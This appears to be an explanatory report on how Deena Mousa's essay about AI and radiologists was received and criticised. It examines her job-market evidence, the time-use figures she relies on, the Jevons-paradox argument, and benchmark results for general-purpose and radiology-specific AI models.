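# Reception and criticism of Deena Mousa's essay on AI and radiologists

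## What the essay argued and how it spread

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and MRIs, have been a test case in arguments over AI and employment for about a decade. This began in 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and compared the profession to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff but hasn't yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the other AI researchers on stage, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, objected.

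In September 2025 Deena Mousa, a lead researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, revisited that prediction in an essay for the magazine Works in Progress, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Her evidence against it comes from the American job market. Residency programs, where new doctors train in a specialty, offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, four percent more than the year before. Vacancy rates were at all-time highs. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015, making radiology the country's second-highest-paid medical specialty. Radiology software was also plentiful. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, had cleared more than 700 radiology models, and as early as 2017 a model called CheXNet had beaten a panel of board-certified radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays.

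Gans, who wrote a direct response to the essay, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his prescription that medical schools should stop producing radiologists. Mousa's job figures are strong evidence against the prescription. In most of her essay, she tries to explain why it failed even though AI learned to read some scans very well.

### Three explanations

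Her first explanation is that models do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks, which are standardized tests that score a model on a fixed set of cases. Most of the products look for one finding in one kind of scan, such as lung nodules on a chest CT. A radiologist using them for a day's work would have to switch between dozens, and would get back a list of separate answers rather than a description of the image. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer also account for about 60 percent of models but only a minority of the imaging done in the US.

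A model's performance can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a new hospital, partly because hospitals use slightly different equipment and record data in different ways. Among the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent were tested on data from a single hospital. Training sets tend to include cases with an unambiguous diagnosis and exclude images that are dark, blurred or shot at an odd angle, so the models learn most from cases that doctors already find easy. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as hemorrhages because the staples leave bright streaks on the image.

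Her most detailed example is computer-aided diagnosis (CAD), software older than deep learning that marks suspicious areas on an image for a doctor. It did well in early trials on mammograms, and the FDA approved it in 1998. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, began paying for it in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74 percent of US mammograms. But when researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 community clinics, seven of which had adopted CAD, they found that the software led to 20 percent more biopsies without detecting more cancers. Medicare stopped paying extra for it in 2018.

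Mousa attributed part of the problem to how doctors used the software. In a 2004 trial, 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with the software's prompts and found barely half of the malignancies. A different group read the same films without prompts and found 68 percent. The gap was largest for cancers the software had missed, possibly because readers took the absence of a mark as reassurance. Since the two groups were made up of different readers, the prompts may not explain the whole gap. The result is still relevant to today's tools, despite the age of the software, because greater accuracy does not by itself stop doctors from relying on a model.

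Mousa's second explanation is that regulators and insurers resist removing the doctor. The FDA distinguishes assistive imaging software, which needs a physician to read the scan and sign the report, from autonomous software, which does not. Makers of assistive tools only have to match what is already on the market, while makers of autonomous tools must show that their software will reject any scan that is blurry, comes from an unusual scanner or falls outside its competence, since a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Mousa cites IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage, as a product that met this standard. It accepts only adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist if glare or poor focus spoils the image. Because IDx-DR is an eye-care product, it illustrates the FDA's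 demands better than the state of radiology. Companies also need new approval when they retrain an approved model, which helps explain why products on sale lag behind the best available technology.

Malpractice insurers are even more cautious. Standard contracts now often limit cover to interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer, Berkley, has a clause labelled "Absolute AI Exclusion". To work around this, the vendor of IDx-DR promises to reimburse clinics for the software's errors if they use it exactly as the label prescribes. Gans sees the approval rules as regulation that slows adoption, but he considers the insurers' worry that one fault would be repeated across many patients a real risk that would exist under any rules.

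Mousa's third explanation is that radiologists spend a minority of their time reading scans. She relies on a study that followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 and found that they spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent more time on overseeing examinations, advising the treating doctors and occasionally patients, teaching, and checking imaging orders combined. If software took over some of the reading, radiologists could spend more time on these other tasks. Readers soon disputed the figure, mostly by questioning which radiologists it describes.

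### Cheaper scans and more of them

Mousa then argues that radiologists might become busier even if AI could read scans accurately and regulators let it do so alone. The reason is the Jevons paradox, in which a service becomes cheaper or faster and people may use so much more of it that the total work on it rises. This happens only if volume grows by a larger proportion than output per hour.

Mousa cites as a precedent the switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year of going filmless. After departments digitized, the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients discharged from emergency departments, and from 84 hours to 35 for admitted patients. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per 1,000 insured patients in the US rose 60 percent,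 with no matching rise in doctor visits. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional trauma cases, became common. According to Mousa, no radiologists lost their jobs in the process.

These numbers support her argument better for X-rays than for CT. If output per hour for X-rays rises 27 percent while volume rises 60 percent, total reading time rises by about a quarter (1.60 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.26). For CT, where output per hour rose 98 percent, the same growth in volume would reduce total reading time by about a fifth (1.60 ÷ 1.98 ≈ 0.81). The paradox therefore holds for CT only if its use roughly doubled or more, which may have happened, but Mousa gives no separate figure. The comparison is rough because the productivity numbers come from one Canadian hospital and the volume number from insured Americans. In the comments at Works in Progress, a radiologist who otherwise praised the essay objected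 that the growth in CT and MRI was well under way before digitization.

A second gap in the argument is between the film era and the present boom. Mousa cites an estimate that only 48 percent of radiologists use AI, and a survey in which 19 percent of respondents who had started piloting or deploying it reported a "high" degree of success. With so little use, AI can hardly be the main reason radiologists are busy. The pay and vacancy figures show that AI has not reduced demand so far. Her case that it could increase demand rests on the film era, and her closing line, "the better the machines, the busier radiologists have become", is easy to read as a stronger causal claim than her evidence supports.

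Mousa limits her claim to the "first years of diffusion" and says it holds only until the common hurdles are overcome. She accepts that models able to handle many tasks may widen coverage, and that sharp increases in AI capabilities "could certainly alter this dynamic". But she thinks some hurdles would remain even with better models, because someone would still have to counsel the patient, carry the malpractice risk and satisfy the regulators.

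She also contrasts radiology with content moderation, where machines make 94 percent of decisions at Facebook and 98 percent at Instagram. She expects more human work, at least initially, in jobs where tasks are diverse, stakes are high and demand is elastic, meaning that people want much more of the service when its price or waiting time falls. She says that many of the more sophisticated knowledge jobs fit this description, but she does not examine any of them.

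### How the essay spread

Works in Progress sent out the essay in its newsletter on 25 September 2025, according to the law firm Reed Smith's commentary, *Why is AI not replacing the demand for radiologists' services?* The technology site Slashdot ran a summary the same day, *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, which reduced the argument to its figures and left out the limits Mousa placed on it. The summary also described the part of the job other than reading scans as work "that current AI cannot perform", which she had not claimed.

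Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also shared the essay on X that day and added his own view of which jobs AI would change first. His post spread the essay well beyond people interested in medicine. For example, Blockchain News' *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* turned it into a note for traders in AI-linked shares and crypto tokens. A long thread followed on the programmers' forum Hacker News, where radiologists disagreed about how close AI was to doing their work.

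The newsletter Understanding AI had reprinted the essay as a guest post by Mousa, with credit to Works in Progress, by 2 October, when a contributor to a health forum posted extracts from the reprint in HIFA's *Dr Bot* (2025). In 2026 Works in Progress issued an audio version read by Stuart Ritchie, *The algorithm will see you now, Out Loud*. The newsletter version's subtitle cited all-time high demand for human radiologists, while the audio version's subtitle is "replacing humans with AI is harder than it seems", which does not depend on current job figures.

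Much of this attention consisted of sharing the essay rather than discussing its argument. Gans did discuss the argument, partly by going back to *Prediction Machines*, a book he co-wrote after hearing Hinton speak. He was nervous that he and his co-authors had just repeated Hinton's prediction. The book had instead listed five roles that humans would keep in medical imaging in the short and medium term, including choosing the image, interpreting the machine's output and overruling it. It left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill them. Economists were therefore making Mousa's distinction between reading scans and being a radiologist before she wrote her essay.

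### Noah Smith's reading

The economics writer Noah Smith centred *Why do we still have so many radiologists?* (2025) on that distinction. The Australian site Inside Story ran the article on 17 October. It is about 800 words long and quotes at length from Mousa's essay, which Smith calls excellent. His own contribution is to rank her reasons.

Smith calls two of the reasons pedestrian: AI models perform much worse outside their training data, and people don't trust them, so regulators and health insurers sometimes insist on a human radiologist. He finds two others more profound. The first is that a radiologist's job is broader than AI engineers realise. Smith argues that these engineers know better than anyone what their models can do, but they don't know what a radiologist does all day. They know that radiologists read scans but overlook the supervising, advising and teaching. He concludes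 that they will be slow to build systems for those other tasks, and that nobody can say when such systems would match people at all of them. The second reason, which he takes almost entirely from Mousa, is that AI raises productivity and so lowers cost, which lets more patients have scans and increases demand for radiologists' labour. He adds that engineers who look mainly at capabilities tend not to think about this wider economic system. He ends by saying that Hinton "might someday be right" but so far has been wrong.

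Smith's ranking reverses the essay's emphasis. Mousa devotes most of her essay, and most of her studies, to the reasons he calls pedestrian. The reasons he prefers rest on one time-use study from 2012 and on the switch from film. The claim about what engineers don't know is Smith's own. It plausibly explains Hinton's mistake, and at least one commenter under the essay, who identified as a radiologist, complained of the same ignorance among AI developers. But neither Smith nor Mousa offers evidence about how well AI companies understand the job. Smith also treats insurance only briefly. Mousa writes that malpractice insurers are responding to the risk that one defect could harm many patients at once, which is a more specific worry than distrust.

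### The radiologist example in 2026

By early 2026 the example had spread to business and politics, usually without Mousa's name. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a CNN article that the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab reposted in February, reports that technology executives brought it up several times at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January and that it appeared in a White House paper on AI and the economy. The article does not mention Mousa. It quotes Jack Karsten, a research fellow at Georgetown University, saying that AI is increasing demand for radiologists' services, while the radiology experts CNN interviewed pointed to an ageing population and greater demand for imaging in diagnosis. Mousa does not discuss ageing, which could explain part of the boom without Jevons paradox.

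Fortune published its version, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (2026), in May and again in July. He does not name Mousa either, and his figures are newer than hers: average pay of $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year, and 7,469 open job postings in May 2026. He reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people who predict the end of radiology confuse the task of reading scans with the whole job. He also quotes Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, who said on the Possible podcast that AI had not wiped out radiologists: "Maybe it will eventually, but not in the last five years." Neither remark, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports it, refers to Mousa. Huang's point is close to her third explanation, but Gans and his co-authors had made a similar one years earlier, so the resemblance is weak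 evidence that he took it from her.

The Atlantic's *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs*, by Rogé Karma, opens with the same contrast between Hinton's forecast and radiologists' pay, again without crediting Mousa. Karma calls Hinton "half right" because some tools outperform specialists at detecting injuries or disease. He says the number of radiologists has grown by 17 percent since 2016, while Christoph Herpfer, a University of Virginia economist quoted in Fortune, puts the growth at about 10 percent over ten years. These articles show how widely the example spread, but they should not count as independent confirmation of Mousa's explanations.

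Hinton had already revised his view by the time Mousa wrote her essay. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now predicted that AI and radiologists together would do most medical image interpretation, and that AI would make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". Mousa's essay came out four months later and quotes only the 2016 remark.

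## Whether the essay described radiologists' work correctly

The most specific factual criticism of the essay concerns Mousa's statement in Works in Progress that radiologists spend "a minority of their time on diagnostics" and most of it on other activities, such as talking to patients and fellow clinicians. Her evidence is the 36 percent figure from *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues, 2013). A trained observer followed 14 staff radiologists at three Vancouver-area hospitals, one academic and two community. According to *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013), the observer logged about 154 hours over 20 working days in October and November 2012. All the shifts began at 8 a.m. and ended between 4 and 5 p.m.

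The radiologists spent 36.4 percent of their time interpreting images, 12.7 percent on protocols (deciding how to carry out each requested scan) and 7.1 percent on personal time. The remaining 43.8 percent covered supervising scans, image-guided procedures, teaching, meetings, consulting with other doctors and direct patient care. The study's abstract includes protocol work in the 43.8 percent, but the shares add up to 100 only if it is separate. Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day* reports that the procedures alone took 10.9 percent of the day.

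A commenter at Works in Progress made the most detailed objection to Mousa's use of these numbers. The commenter calculated that talking with colleagues came to only 17.8 percent, and that the rest was mainly teaching and interventional radiology, in which doctors perform image-guided procedures. Many radiologists do neither. The commenter also saw no reason to count meals and personal time as part of the job.

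This objection is only partly right. The researchers left out interventional radiologists because including them would have raised the share of time spent on work other than reading images, but the diagnostic radiologists they followed also did some procedures.

Excluding personal time, which presumably includes meals, leaves reading at 39.2 percent of the remaining time (36.4 ÷ 92.9). Excluding procedures as well raises that to 44.4 percent (36.4 ÷ 82.0). Teaching is harder to exclude because it is mixed in with supervision and meetings. If the commenter's 17.8 percent is right, these activities together take about 15 percent of the day, and excluding all of them would raise the reading share to 54.4 percent (36.4 ÷ 66.9). Without the disputed categories, the Vancouver radiologists spent between 44 and 54 percent of their time reading.

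Mousa's figure is therefore accurate for the whole working day, but "diagnostics" is too broad a term for what the study measured, which was image interpretation. Making a diagnosis also includes choosing the right scan and advising the treating doctor on what it means.

### Which radiologists the figure describes

A reader of Understanding AI's reprint of the Works in Progress essay said that many radiologists now work entirely from home, with almost no patient contact and little contact with other clinicians, so hospital staff may not represent the profession. The study can't settle this, since it covered only radiologists working on site during the day. Its lead author, Deljit Dhanoa, was a former emergency physician who thought other doctors misunderstood the job. *Radiologists spend only 36.4% of their time reading images, study* (Ko, 2013) reports that he also wanted radiologists to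 show they were indispensable by doing more than reading images.

Other estimates of how much time radiologists spend reading are higher. Lamya Atweh and colleagues, whose 2022 study Radiology Business covered, had observers watch radiologists at a children's hospital in Ohio for 61 hours and found that reading took 52 percent of their time. Irish consultants who answered a survey estimated that other work took 35 percent of their week, which leaves about 65 percent for reading. In the AMA's *What it's really like in diagnostic radiology*, a doctor employed by a group practice in Washington state estimates that he spends about 80 percent of his time reading. That is one person's estimate, but his job is the kind that Mousa's critics had in mind.

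Her example of talking to patients is the weakest part of the sentence. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (2025), Curtis Langlotz, a professor of radiology at Stanford, averaged the Vancouver data with a study of a single trainee specialist in brain imaging. He estimated that radiologists spend 0.2 percent of their working time communicating with patients and about 11 percent communicating with doctors, nurses and technologists. In the survey *The identity and role of the radiologist in 2020*, 76 percent of the European radiologists surveyed said they regularly met patients face to face, most often during ultrasound examinations, though these meetings may take up little of their day.

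### Why the reading share matters

The larger the share of radiologists' work that reading takes up, the more demand for scans would have to grow to keep radiologists employed. For example, if AI removed all reading time and every other task grew in step with the number of scans, each scan would need only 1 − *r* as much of a radiologist's time, where *r* is reading's share of the work. Each radiologist could then handle 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) times as many scans.

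| Time counted | Reading share | Scans per radiologist | Growth in scans needed to keep everyone employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole day, as Mousa cites it | 36.4% | 1.57 times | 57% |
| Without personal time | 39.2% | 1.64 times | 64% |
| Also without procedures | 44.4% | 1.80 times | 80% |
| Also without teaching, supervision and meetings | 54.4% | 2.19 times | 119% |
| Assumed share for a job that is mostly reading | 70% | 3.33 times | 233% |

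The complaint about meals matters because lunch doesn't get longer when there are more scans, so it can't fill the time that AI frees up. The same is true of teaching if the number of trainees doesn't change.

Mousa cites a 60 percent rise in imaging from 2000 to 2008. A similar rise would just cover the 57 percent in the first row but would fall short of the figures in all the other rows. It would leave work for fewer than half of the radiologists who spend 70 percent of their time reading scans (1.60 ÷ 3.33 ≈ 0.48). Her argument that other tasks would protect radiologists is therefore much weaker for those who mostly read scans.

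The illustration is deliberately extreme, and the share matters less if AI saves only part of the reading time. Langlotz estimated how much time 15 kinds of AI tool would save on each of a radiologist's tasks over five years, using his own judgement where he found no published evidence. His base case is a 33 percent fall in hours worked, with a range of 14 to 49 percent. He started with performing and interpreting scans as 66.7 percent of a radiologist's work. That share includes procedures, so it isn't comparable with the Vancouver figure. When he raised the share to 80 percent, the fall in hours grew only to 35 percent.

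Langlotz expects growth in imaging to more than make up for this decline, and notes that the volume of cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, has nearly doubled in a decade. At that pace, imaging would grow by about 41 percent in five years, and total hours in his base case would still fall by about 5 percent (1.41 × 0.67 ≈ 0.95). Radiologists would keep all their hours if imaging grew faster or if hospitals adopted the tools more slowly. Langlotz thinks slower adoption is likely, and describes his projections as the upper end of a range.

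### What radiologists and a developer said

Commenters choose to write, most are anonymous, and nobody checked their credentials, so the number who agreed with Mousa is weak evidence of what radiologists in general think. Their comments are more useful for the reasons they give.

Two commenters at Works in Progress who described themselves as radiologists called the essay accurate. One said that AI tools help with simple but tedious tasks, such as finding lung nodules or rib fractures, but are nowhere near making the complex, "big picture" diagnosis. The other, a former professor now in community practice, also objected that CT and MRI were already growing before digitization. If so, some of the growth that Mousa treats as an example of Jevons paradox would have happened anyway. A third commenter called the essay "replete with misconceptions" but didn't identify any, and complained mostly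 about AI developers.

A commenter who had worked on AI for mammography put much of the blame on the products. After deep learning took off, this developer wrote, dozens of companies trained models on whatever data they could find, and most of the results were junk. The developer said that companies typically validated a model on about 300 cases labelled by three radiologists and left out those on which the three disagreed, which are the hard cases a model most needs to handle. Mousa described the same bias towards easy cases in training data, but the developer found it in the tests too. The account also suggests that better products could do much better. The developer said that a trial of their own product at 15 sites cut radiologists' workload by about half and found more cancers, but that clinics still resisted it because admitting to missed cancers looked bad. The developer named neither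 the product nor the trial, so these results are hard to check.

On Hacker News, the sharpest disagreement was between two radiologists who both program. An interventional radiologist with a master's degree in computer science thought AI almost certainly could, or would, read images better than people. This radiologist still expected radiologists to keep their jobs, because the law requires a radiologist to sign each report. Radiologists in private practice already read perhaps 60 to 100 studies a day, close to the human limit, and checking an AI's report properly would take nearly as long as writing one.

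A diagnostic radiologist with 20 years of experience rejected the premise, having used several of the latest products and found that none was "even in the ballpark" and most contributed nothing. The radiologist argued that human anatomy and disease vary almost without limit, so radiologists regularly see things that no training set contains. In reply, another reader tried to show that the variation is manageable by multiplying 100 shades of grey by the 26 million points in a CT scan. This gives about 2.6 billion possible scans, though the reader wrote 262 million. The correct number is 100 to the power of 26 million, as other readers more or less pointed out.

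The diagnostic radiologist also said that two identical X-rays of children's wrists can have different correct readings, depending on where the wrist hurts and what happened to it. More images wouldn't help a model with this, although the patient's history might.

The two radiologists agree that their jobs are safe for now, but for incompatible reasons. If the diagnostic radiologist is right, better models would remove the main obstacle to replacing them, whereas the interventional radiologist's reason would hold as long as someone still has to check and sign. Another commenter doubted that this requirement would last, predicting that radiologists who kept finding that the AI was right would end up clicking "approve" all day, and that hospitals would lobby to change the law.

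### Whether checking and signing is a bottleneck

The best data on this come from *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), which was not a response to Mousa. It covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans from before and after a large hospital system began using AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. The software assisted radiologists, who still signed every report. It moved suspicious scans to the top of the queue and showed an alert, but the alert nearly always came after the radiologist had opened the scan, so in practice the software worked as a second opinion.

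Radiologists agreed with the software 97 percent of the time when it found no clot and 84 percent of the time when it flagged one. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis went from 3.57 hours to 3.72. This fits the bottleneck claim but is not a sensitive test of it, because most of those hours are presumably spent waiting. Once a radiologist has started a draft, finishing the report takes a median of about 15 minutes, so a saving of a few minutes could easily go unnoticed in the total.

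The number of these scans that each radiologist read in a month rose from 5.3 to 10.4. This covers only one type of scan, so it doesn't show that radiologists' overall productivity doubled. Even the higher figure is a small fraction of what the interventional radiologist on Hacker News described as a day's work. There is also little reason to credit AI with the rise. The hospitals went from about 300 of these scans a month in 2013 to about 900 by 2020, and the first sites installed the software only in August 2019. Fewer radiologists also shared the work, with 187 signing reports in the AI period compared with 309 before it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues acknowledge that staffing changes or longer-term trends could explain the increase, and they have not yet estimated the software's causal effect. In their abstract, they are less cautious and present the figures as a sign that AI improves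 workflow.

Other studies of AI for pulmonary embolism have also found no faster reporting. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026) covers a Yale presentation in which AI triage improved neither turnaround time nor length of hospital stay. An earlier study from the University of Alabama at Birmingham found shorter waits for patients but no improvement in accuracy or report turnaround, according to AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?* The mammography developer explained results like these by saying that a radiologist with 50 cases to read that day has to read all 50, whatever order they come in.

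Checking AI output can even add work. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026), Andrew Moriarity, a diagnostic radiologist in Michigan who calls himself an AI optimist, says that false positives and hallucinations give him more decisions to make every day. The founder of Qure.ai, which makes radiology software, says in the same article that his company markets its products more for earlier diagnosis than for a lighter workload.

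The bottleneck lasts only as long as radiologists really check the software's findings, and the pulmonary embolism data leave some doubt that they do. Radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the software flagged in the first year, but only 12 percent in the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or started to defer to it. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that a similar tool at another hospital system, Northwell Health, matched radiologists on 97.8 percent of 32,501 scans. Either the tool or the radiologist was wrong on the roughly 700 others, so some checking is clearly still needed.

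None of these tools wrote the report, which is the case the interventional radiologist had in mind. For AI-drafted reports, Langlotz cites evidence of a 15 percent productivity gain on X-rays, and he assumes 20 percent across all scans. With a 15 percent gain, a report takes about 87 percent as long as before, which is close to the claim that checking takes nearly as much time. The larger savings in his model for X-rays and mammograms come from his assumption that AI could clear 40 percent of X-rays and half of mammograms without human review. Hospitals could do that only if they no longer needed a radiologist's signature on every report.

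## Whether general-purpose AI models change the argument

Most of Mousa's evidence about how well AI reads scans comes from narrow models, the single-purpose tools that make up most of the market. In the comments at Works in Progress, a reader who agreed with much of the essay said Mousa should have given more weight to general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude, which companies train on broad collections of text and images.

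The reader thought this broad training could help such models handle scans from unfamiliar hospitals, and that data from each new hospital might improve them more than it would improve a narrow model. They can also take in clinical notes, lab results and the patient's history along with the scan. They could use a narrow model as a tool, or fine-tune one, when a question needs a precise answer. The reader conceded that large companies might find it especially hard to get hospital data, and that these models would "never be 100% accurate".

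None of this is a prediction that radiologists will lose their jobs. The reader preferred to ask whether AI shortens waits and improves diagnosis. Another commenter, under Understanding AI's reprint of the Works in Progress essay, did expect replacement. This commenter called radiology "essentially pattern recognition" and thought that pressure to cut costs would make insurers and hospital companies adopt AI quickly. The claims that general-purpose models will read scans better and that better reading will lead to replacement are separate, and the evidence for each is different.

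Mousa largely accepts the first claim, and adds that different training data could reduce the gaps in what models cover. In response to the second, she argues that counselling, malpractice and regulation remain hurdles, and that each makes full replacement "the expensive, risky option". But she gives no test results for general-purpose models.

### Scores on difficult cases

The most direct comparison comes from the CRASH Lab, a research group at Ashoka University in India. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) compares four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five general-purpose models on 50 difficult cases: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Each case was shown as a single image with no patient history. Participants had to name the most specific diagnosis they could, and got half a mark for a partly correct answer. *Gemini 3.0 Pro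 Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's November 2025 test of a newer Google model on the same cases.

| Reader | When tested | Score on the 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | Published September 2025 | 83% |
| Radiology trainees | Published September 2025 | 45% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30% |
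| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | August 2025 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | August 2025 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, through its website | November 2025 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, through its programming interface | November 2025 | 57% (average of three runs) |

The best score nearly doubled in about three months. In their first paper, Datta and colleagues had suspected that the models failed to recognize what was in the image because of fundamental limits, which larger models or longer reasoning might not fix. They had some reason to think so, since GPT-5 scored 25 percent at its lowest reasoning setting and 26 percent at its highest, which took six times as long. Gemini 3.0 Pro then correctly diagnosed a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a different bowel problem.

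The headline finding that Gemini 3.0 Pro outperformed trainees is less certain. The first paper reports that trainees scored 45 percent overall, but 57 percent on CT, 58 percent on MRI and 53 percent on X-rays. Those three figures average about 56 percent, so either the total or the breakdown is wrong. If 56 percent is right, the model only matched the trainees. Averaging the radiologists' scores the same way gives about 87 percent, so their lead was large either way.

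The second version of the lab's test appeared in mid-2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the test also scores how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, or about 77 percent of the radiologists' total.

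On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro was the best model and nearly matched the radiologists. Much of the remaining gap therefore comes from overconfidence, as several leading models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so the gap may already be smaller.

These scores don't translate directly into performance in a hospital. Both versions concentrate on hard cases, while much of a radiologist's day is common conditions and normal scans. The first version, Radiology's Last Exam, also left out a large part of the work by giving the models an image that someone had already chosen. A CT scan can contain hundreds of slices, and a radiologist has to find the abnormal one before interpreting it.

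On the other hand, it did not include patient histories, and the reader at Works in Progress expected the ability to use them to be one of the advantages of general-purpose models. Another commenter there pointed to a Microsoft system that, in June 2025, correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of the New England Journal of Medicine case records it was tested on, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. That result is evidence that AI can reason through a complicated case, which is a different skill from reading a scan.

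Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven leading AI systems 32 real cases, each pairing scans with a short history, and had experts grade the answers against what had happened to the patient. They found that the models "stop reading an image at the first finding". Radiologists can make this mistake too, and it is serious because a patient with an obvious fracture may also have a tumour. Sharma and colleagues chose cases with features known to mislead a reader who relies on pattern matching, so the study can't show how often models fail in ordinary work. It does suggest that giving a model the patient's history isn't enough to make it search the whole image.

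### Models built for radiology

The strongest evidence that AI has moved beyond Mousa's description comes from models trained on scans and radiology reports. These models fall between narrow and general-purpose AI, and a single one can cover hundreds of findings. Mousa wrote that "for every individual question, a new model is required". This was a fair description of most products on sale, but researchers can now build models for which it is no longer true.

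Agrawal, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, Pillar-0, on about 155,000 CT and breast MRI exams and tested it on 366 findings. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random scan with the finding than to a random scan without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Pillar-0 averaged between 0.83 and 0.90 depending on the type of scan, and beat medical models from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Stanford on 319 of the 366 findings. Agrawal and colleagues did not compare it with radiologists, or with GPT, Claude or the standard Gemini models.

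Pillar-0's developers attribute its lead partly to the fact that the other companies' models cut a CT scan into separate flat images and discard much of its range of greys. Pillar-0 processes the scan as a volume and uses several brightness settings, much as a radiologist does. Most general-purpose models probably face the same difficulty with CT, and broad training alone wouldn't fix it.

Pillar-0 also did well on abdominal scans from Stanford, which had not supplied its original training data. It averaged 0.82 there, compared with 0.86 on those from its home institution. This is weaker evidence about unfamiliar hospitals than it looks, because testing involved training a simple classifier for each finding on top of the finished model, apparently including at Stanford. A hospital that installed Pillar-0 might still have to adapt it to local data, as Mousa said of narrow models, but it might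 need much less data to do so. In a test on brain hemorrhages, Pillar-0 reached an AUC above 0.95 with a twentieth of the data that the next most efficient model needed.

A Chinese model called DAMO RADAR has come closer to matching radiologists. Researchers at Alibaba and a hospital affiliated with Zhejiang University published it in Science on 18 September 2026. It looks for 146 findings in contrast-enhanced CT scans of the abdomen, and learned from existing hospital reports instead of images doctors had marked up by hand. In a test on 300 patients, it outperformed all 15 junior radiologists and eight of the 11 senior ones, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). The other three senior radiologists did slightly better than the model.

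RADAR also performed well outside the hospital where it was developed. *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives an average AUC of 0.913 on 39,160 internal tests and about 0.895 at eight other medical centres. Each of those centres covered only 68 to 136 of the findings, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the decline is small compared with the drops of up to 20 percentage points that Mousa cites for narrow models. This supports the reader's expectation that broader training would help at unfamiliar hospitals, although RADAR's training was broad only within abdominal CT.

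In July 2026 the company Harrison.ai published the most lopsided comparison between a radiology model and general-purpose ones, using its own X-ray model. For *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues built a mock version of the exam that British radiologists take to qualify, with 16 papers of 25 abnormal X-rays each. Their best system had a median score of 86.5 out of 125, compared with 44 for GPT-5.4. The average pass mark was 73.2, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 failed every paper.

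That gap probably exaggerates the difference. The company ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off, limited Claude to very short answers, and used Google's Flash model instead of a larger one. A language model also graded the answers. Harrison.Rad 1.5's lead was much smaller on multiple-choice questions about diagnosis, where it scored 82.0 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 77.6 percent. Training on medical images also doesn't guarantee an advantage. In the second version of Radiology's Last Exam, models built for medicine did worse than the leading general-purpose ones, according to The Decoder.

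Harrison.ai's results are also relevant to the reader's idea of using other models as tools. The score of 86.5 came from a version that can use the company's other models, while Harrison.Rad 1.5 on its own had a median of 73.5. However, the combined version did worse on the multiple-choice diagnosis questions, at 78.0 percent. SmartX Lab's *Towards generalizable AI in medicine via Generalist–Specialist Collaboration* (2026) describes a different form of the idea, in which a broad medical model weighs the outputs of specialist models and makes the final diagnosis.

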